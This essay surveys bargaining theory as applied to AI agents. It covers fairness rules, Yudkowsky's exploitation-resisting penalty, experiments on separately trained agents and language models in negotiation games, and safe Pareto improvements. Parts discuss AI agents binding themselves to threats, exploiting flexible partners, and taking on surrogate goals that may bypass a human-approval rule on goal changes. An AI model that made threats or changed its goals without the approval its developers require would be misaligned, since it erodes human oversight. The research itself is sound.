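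The dispute over procedures can also take the form of a dispute over how negotiators may behave. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, designed a single game that yields either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, depending on how far players can revise their claims. It has four stages:

1. Each player makes a claim.
2. Each player names a probability that the talks will collapse if the opponent insists on their own claim. The player who names the lower probability becomes the leader.
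3. The leader proposes a compromise.
4. The other player accepts it or insists on their original claim, in which case the talks collapse with the probability that the leader named.

If players can revise their claims freely, a high claim does no harm, so both agents claim the whole pie. Each names a 38.2 per cent chance of collapse, and the leader proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. The other agent would get 61.8 per cent of its maximum payoff by accepting and the same on average by insisting on the whole pie, so it would gain nothing from an ultimatum.

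If players cannot revise their claims, a high claim weakens a player's position. Suppose agent 1 claims 66.7 per cent of the pie and agent 2 claims 38.2. Agent 1 would accept up to a 7.3 per cent chance of collapse rather than agree to agent 2's terms, but agent 2 would accept only 6.6 per cent rather than agree to agent 1's. Agent 1 can therefore make agent 2 give in by threatening a 7 per cent chance of collapse, and agent 2 has no winning reply. Only claims equal to the Nash shares protect both agents from such a threat.

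Agent 1 would therefore want a ban on revisions, while agent 2 would want no limits on them. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn found that limits between these extremes can produce every division between the two solutions. They also found that more freedom to revise claims below the maximum never leaves a negotiator worse off, so one whose employer forbids concessions may get a worse deal.

Agreeing on a procedure is easier before the parties know their positions. If each is equally likely to end up in agent 1's position or agent 2's, all these procedures offer both of them the same prospects, so neither has a selfish reason to prefer one. Once they know their positions, choosing a procedure is no easier than choosing a rule.

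### Accepting less so that the other side gets less

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, suggested a way for agents to keep their different ideas of fairness and still avoid total failure. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considers two agents who can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. They get (12, 12) if both cooperate in every round and (8, 8) if both defect in every round.

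Suppose agent 1 thinks (12, 12) is fair, but agent 2 offers to cooperate in only three of the four rounds, which yields (9, 14). Agent 1 would gain by accepting, since it would get 9 instead of the 8 it gets without a deal. Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because agents who could see that it accepts such offers would never offer it anything better.

Agent 2 may, however, sincerely believe that the fair result is (11, 13). (The game's payoffs cannot quite produce this result, so the numbers are only illustrative.) If agent 1 accepted (11, 13), it would reward agents for adopting ideas of fairness that favor themselves. Yudkowsky's compromise is a result such as (10, 11). Agent 2 gets less than the 12 it would have had under agent 1's idea of fairness, and agent 1 gets less than the 11 it would have had under agent 2's, so neither gains from holding its own view. Both still do better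 than at (8, 8).

In practice, each agent would prepare a list that starts with the result it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for both sides and less fair to the agent that wrote the list. With the writer's own payoff first, a list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The agents go down their lists until they find something both can accept, and defect if they find nothing. They do not need a common scale of utility, because each agent only checks whether the other gets less than it would have at the fair point. The other agent's loss has to be real, though. A buyer who accepts half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price loses nothing if another seller will supply the rest on the same terms.

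In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a variant that wastes less. Each agent gets what the *other* agent considers its fair share. Agent 2 thinks agent 1 should get 11 and agent 1 thinks agent 2 should get 12, so the result is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the pie example, if agent 1 uses the Nash solution and agent 2 the egalitarian one, they would get 72.4 per cent of the pie between them instead of nothing.

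Another commenter objected that an agent's idea of fairness now affects only the other agent's payoff, so it could lower what it considers the other's fair share out of spite or as a threat without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's penalty removes this freedom. The penalty also matters when some agents are pushovers who accept any idea of fairness. Suppose agent 2 can ask for 12 or 13. Asking for 13 gets it 13 from a pushover but only 11 from an agent that applies the penalty, so asking for 13 is better only if more than half of the agents it meets are pushovers. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 1, about one pushover in eleven agents would be enough. With no penalty, as in Armstrong's variant, a single pushover would be enough.

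A larger penalty therefore protects better against exploitation but loses more when two agents honestly disagree. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) works out a case in which each agent thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, while full cooperation would give each 1. Each agent lowers the other's allowed payoff from 0.8 by 0.1 for every unit that its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, compared with 0.8 under Armstrong's variant.

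None of this helps if one of the agents refuses to take part, and an agent may expect to gain by refusing. Suppose agent 2 is 80 per cent sure that agent 1 would give in to a firm demand for (9, 14) rather than settle for (8, 8). Agent 2 then expects 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.8 from refusing any compromise and making that demand, more than the 11 it would get from the compromise. With these payoffs, agent 2 expects to gain by refusing whenever it thinks agent 1 is more likely than not to give in. If it acts on that belief and is wrong, both agents lose.

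Because the compromise makes a clash less harmful, agent 1 risks less by asking for more, so agent 2 may refuse the compromise to keep agent 1 cautious. Agent 1 could promise to ask for no more than it would have if agent 2 had refused. Agent 2 would then have to verify what agent 1 would have done in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than verifying what agent 1 will do now. Later research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, also has to explain why each agent would agree to the change.

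## Separately trained AI agents: from the 2020 argument to the research of 2026

Clifton, whose 2020 essay supplied the example of repeated Chicken, analyzed the deployment of AI agents as a game. The players are the *principals*, the people or organizations that train agents and deploy them to act on their behalf. When a company deploys an agent to negotiate, its payoff depends on which agents other companies deploy, and it may have to choose before it knows what they are. Because the agents will deal with each other many times, the folk theorem gives the principals' game many equilibria, and two teams that each aim for fairness may train their agents toward different ones.

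In Clifton's version of Chicken, one team might think it fair for the players to take turns giving way, which earns player 1 an average of 1.75 a round and player 2 only 0.5. Another team might want equal payoffs, which requires player 1 to give way in twelve rounds for every seven in which player 2 does. Agents trained on these different ideas of fairness could crash when they met.

Beliefs can clash in the same way. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target does not know whether the threatener has bound itself to follow through. The target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, so it should give in only if it thinks the chance of a binding threat is above 30 per cent. If the threatener believes the target puts that chance at 50 per cent, but the target puts it at 20, the threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the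 threat. Clifton saw some hope because principals can talk before they deploy anything. They could build a single agent together, or at least agree on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs in the most dangerous disputes.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend the point to AI development in general. They imagine rival reservation systems that make phantom bookings for their users, and restaurants' systems that overbook in response. Restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, even though every system does what its designers asked.

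### Two fair rules in one small game

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested the argument on learning agents. Their simplest bargaining game has two actions, B and S:

| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. The utilitarian rule picks (4, 1), which has the larger total, and the egalitarian solution picks (2, 2). If both agents can see a fair coin flip and let it decide between these outcomes, they get (3, 1.5) on average. That is the Nash solution, since the product of the payoffs is 4.5 there and 4 at either matching outcome. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because each agent gets three-quarters of its best payoff (3 out of 4 for agent 1 and 1.5 out of 2 for agent 2).

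These two rules therefore give the same result in this game. Dividing each agent's payoffs by its best payoff turns the two outcomes into (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are mirror images. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the scale axiom must then choose the midpoint. The dispute in this game arises from rules that compare the agents' utilities.

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where agents favor different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. They do not count every conflict of interest as normative disagreement. If the possible outcomes had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial principle would lead to a coin toss between them. If the payoffs were (15, 10) and (1, 11), agent 2 would prefer the second outcome, but no impartial principle would justify choosing it.

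The experiments used two learning methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent considers how changing its own strategy will affect what the other learns next, but it is given no rule for dividing gains. In the other method, a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, each agent learns one policy for cooperating, based on a chosen measure of joint welfare, and another for punishing. It switches to punishment when the other agent seems to defect. Stastny and colleagues gave some of these agents the utilitarian measure, which is the total reward, and others an *inequity-averse* one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from that total.

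They then compared *self-play*, in which agents play with the partners they were trained with, with *cross-play*, in which they play with partners trained separately. Separately trained agents usually found the one obvious way to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a similar game about collecting coins. In the bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same measure of welfare and steeply when they had different ones. LOLA also failed in the small game. Some pairs learned to play B and others S, so agents from different pairs often mismatched, even though no one had chosen a principle for them.

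The larger bargaining game takes place on a grid. Two agents can collect a shared coin by stepping on it together, which gives the highest total but benefits one of them more. Each can also collect coins of its own color alone. Under a rule that cares about inequality, the agent that benefits less from the shared coins may sometimes take one of its own without punishment. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 means that the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two measures:

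| | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A matched utilitarian pair scored 0.82, and one clashing pair scored 0.12. When the agents in that clashing pair swapped measures, they scored 0.92, higher than the matched pair. This is probably because, as with the two agents with the pie, the measures clashed only when each agent held the one that favored itself. Part of the damage came from punishment, because the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook the other side's idea of fairness for cheating.

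### Why flexibility invites exploitation

The agents in the last row and column of the table are *norm-adaptive*, meaning they can follow different principles in different circumstances. Each has a list of welfare measures and starts by following one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different measure on the list, the norm-adaptive agent picks again at random. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the measures on its list. In the clash that scored 0.12, making the first agent norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.91, and making the second norm-adaptive instead raised it to 0.69. In the small game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measures in common.

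A flexible agent ends up following the principle of a partner that won't change. Suppose both agents in the small game are flexible. They are equally likely to settle on either outcome, so apart from a few early mismatches they can expect (3, 1.5). Each principal could instead deploy an agent that insists on its favorite outcome:

| | Agent 2 flexible | Agent 2 insists on (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
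| Agent 1 insists on (4, 1) | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, now between the principals. Each expects to gain by insisting if it thinks the other is less than one-third likely to insist.

Stastny and colleagues also proved a limit on agents' payoffs when each sticks to an equilibrium strategy for its own rule. Agent 1's utilitarian strategy is part of an equilibrium that gives agent 2 a payoff of 1, so agent 2 cannot earn more than 1 against that strategy. By the same reasoning, agent 1 cannot earn more than 2 against agent 2's egalitarian strategy. When these two strategies meet, the payoffs can therefore be at most (2, 1). An agent can do better against other rules only by giving up its equilibrium strategy, which opens it to exploitation.

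These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. The researchers discarded runs of the small game in which utilitarian training produced the egalitarian outcome, and LOLA runs of the coin game in which neither agent learned to collect coins. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which real negotiators often hide, and the flexible agents had to recognize only two measures of welfare, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

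### Experiments with language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might share conventions that agents trained from scratch lack. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including Nash's demand game with 100 tokens. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the tokens on average. Two of these models would usually make compatible demands but leave 18 to 36 per cent of the tokens unclaimed. In negotiation games between models from different developers, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent.

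So these models more often asked for too little than too much. But a demand game over 100 tokens is an easy case, because the players' positions are identical, so every impartial rule that picks a single division picks 50–50. The cross-play data also cover only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, with five trials per pairing in each game. The models differed far more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other cooperation games, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive releases. A principal that tests its agent against today's partners may therefore learn little about next year's partners.

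Conventions can help when players want different outcomes. *Battle of the Sexes* is a game like the small one above, in which one player prefers to meet at the opera and the other at a football match. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven of twelve pairings of different models met mostly or entirely at the opera, which favored the player in the first seat, whichever model that was. The opera was also listed first, so the models may have preferred whichever option came first. If so, two agents could choose different options when each agent's principal lists their own favorite first.

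Equal division is another convention, and it works less well when the parties have different needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models negotiated over shared resources for projects with different requirements. Both models asked for the same quantity in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds ended with a worse joint result than they could have reached. The models tended to split the resource evenly without finding out what each side needed.

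A model can also miss a deal because it asks for too much. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One copy made the only offer, and any group could veto it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first group, which was the proposer, offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second group vetoed it. A plan worth 57, 47 and 50 would have given the first group more than the requested plan and left every group better off than no deal.

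Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited all three groups. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The payoffs were already visible, and both prompts included the requirement that the offer get three votes. Every offer that benefited all three groups passed, so the failures came from the proposer's choice of offer. Unlike the failures in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, these did not require disagreement about fairness.

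Communication and longer reasoning do not reliably help AI agents coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), models playing Battle of the Sexes coordinated less overall when they could communicate, and results varied widely with the language of the prompt. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a one-shot game in which two players divide items without talking and can lose points when they claim the same ones. The larger of two OpenAI models contested fewer items and earned more points, but more reasoning did not raise its payoff or the joint total.

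Some good results also depend on the partner. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two of thirteen models consistently did better than the equilibrium benchmark in two-player games without communication. Each had the information that it was playing a copy of itself. A company's agent usually could not rely on that when facing a rival's agent. Agents can also avoid failure by accepting almost any offer. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while humans made concessions out of fairness and agents built to maximize their gains often refused. The totals could still look similar. A principal whose agent accepts most offers has the same problem as one with a flexible agent in the small game, since the other side gains by being firm.

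### Why more capable agents could still fail

Future agents may be able to prove to each other what they will do, for example by showing their code. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a post by the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, explains why such proof solves some problems but not others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can commit to cooperate if the other makes the same commitment. That works because both want the same efficient outcome. In a bargaining problem, the agents must first agree which efficient outcome to commit to.

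*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents that choose programs to bargain for them. Each program can base its demands on the other's program, all commitments are credible, and neither side has private information. The programs may still commit to incompatible demands, such as 50 and 70 per cent of the same resource. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that three ways of preventing this can each fail.

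An agent could read the other's program before making a compatible demand. But an agent that looks first is probably willing to adjust, so the other has a reason to write a program that demands more from any agent that has looked. In the small game, suppose agent 2 expects to get only 1 if it looks. If it commits to (2, 2) without looking, it gets 2 if agent 1 gives way and 0 otherwise, so it should commit if it thinks agent 1 is more likely than not to give way. The same threshold applies to agent 1, which gets 2 by looking and either 4 or 0 by committing to (4, 1) without looking. If each agent thinks the other will probably give way, both commit and both get 0.

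An agent could also write a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands clash, but the other agent can then write a program that makes higher demands of such programs. The last possibility is that the agents reason so similarly that each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts.

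DiGiovanni concludes from this that researchers should ask what AI bargainers would believe about each other, instead of assuming that they will play a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium requires correct expectations, and these agents have a reason to commit before their expectations are correct. One objection is that rational agents would learn to predict each other, as some theorems suggest. DiGiovanni answers that past dealings may have involved lower stakes, and that the other agent may have changed its views since. Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks this might work within clusters of similar agents but not between clusters.

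The argument does not show that failure is inevitable or even likely, and DiGiovanni does not claim that it does. Its strength depends on whether an agent expects the other to penalize caution. If agent 2 expected to get 1.5 by looking first in the small game, it would commit blindly only if it were more than 75 per cent sure that agent 1 would give way.

### A guaranteed minimum

Agents that may fail to agree on a division could still agree to make failure less harmful. Safe Pareto improvements do this without making any agent worse off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory could hold a lottery for it, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning the war. They would not have to agree on a fair division first.

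However, they would have to agree on which improvement to make, and this could bring back the original dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial answer. Each program has a default strategy, and if the defaults lead to an inefficient result, each program names a set of improvements it would accept. The two then adopt an outcome that appears in both sets. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each side can be assured at least the lowest payoff it gets anywhere on the Pareto frontier.

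In the small game, agent 1 gets at least 2 on the frontier and agent 2 gets at least 1. Suppose both insist on their favorite outcomes, which would leave them with (0, 0). Agent 1 can safely add every outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and itself 2 or more. Agent 2 can add every outcome that gives agent 1 exactly 2 and itself 1 or more. These additions overlap at (2, 1), which the agents can reach through a lottery with equal chances of (4, 1), (2, 2) and nothing. Neither addition gives the other agent more than its minimum, so that agent has little reason to bargain harder in response.

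The result, (2, 1), is also the most that two rigid equilibrium strategies could have achieved in the clash that Stastny and colleagues analyzed. It still wastes a third of what the agents could share, and DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that their method cannot guarantee more in general. For a pie that one side could receive in full, the method guarantees nothing, because each side's lowest payoff on the frontier is zero. The agents could raise the guarantee by first ruling out extreme divisions, but they would have to bargain over which ones to rule out. If they considered only divisions between the egalitarian and Nash solutions, the method would guarantee 39.0 per cent to agent 1 and 33.3 per cent to agent 2, the same shares as under Armstrong's variant of Yudkowsky's proposal.

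The guarantee also requires each agent to be certain that the other will not respond to its additions by becoming more demanding. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements that this assumption could fail, because an agent might react to the mere fact that another accepts such improvements, without checking the details. The center also says that the published procedure needs revision because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The proof assumes that agents commit simultaneously, although unpublished work at the center suggests that this may not be essential.

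One proposed safeguard is for each agent to make the same demands whether or not the other joins the arrangement. An agent could meet this condition and still demand more because it expects the arrangement to exist. For example, it might demand 60 per cent from everyone when it would have demanded only 50 if it had known in advance that the other agent would refuse to join. The center has not settled whether agents also need to rule out this kind of increase.

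Developers could also remove the option by accident. One form of safe Pareto improvement gives an agent a *surrogate goal*, something new to care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead of the things its principal cares about. As a precaution, a developer might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, but this could block a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve it. The center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments of this kind. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports what its authors believe are the first experiments on the idea. They compared ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, checking whether a model responded to threats against the new goal as the original model responded to ordinary threats, and whether the change affected its scores on standard benchmarks.
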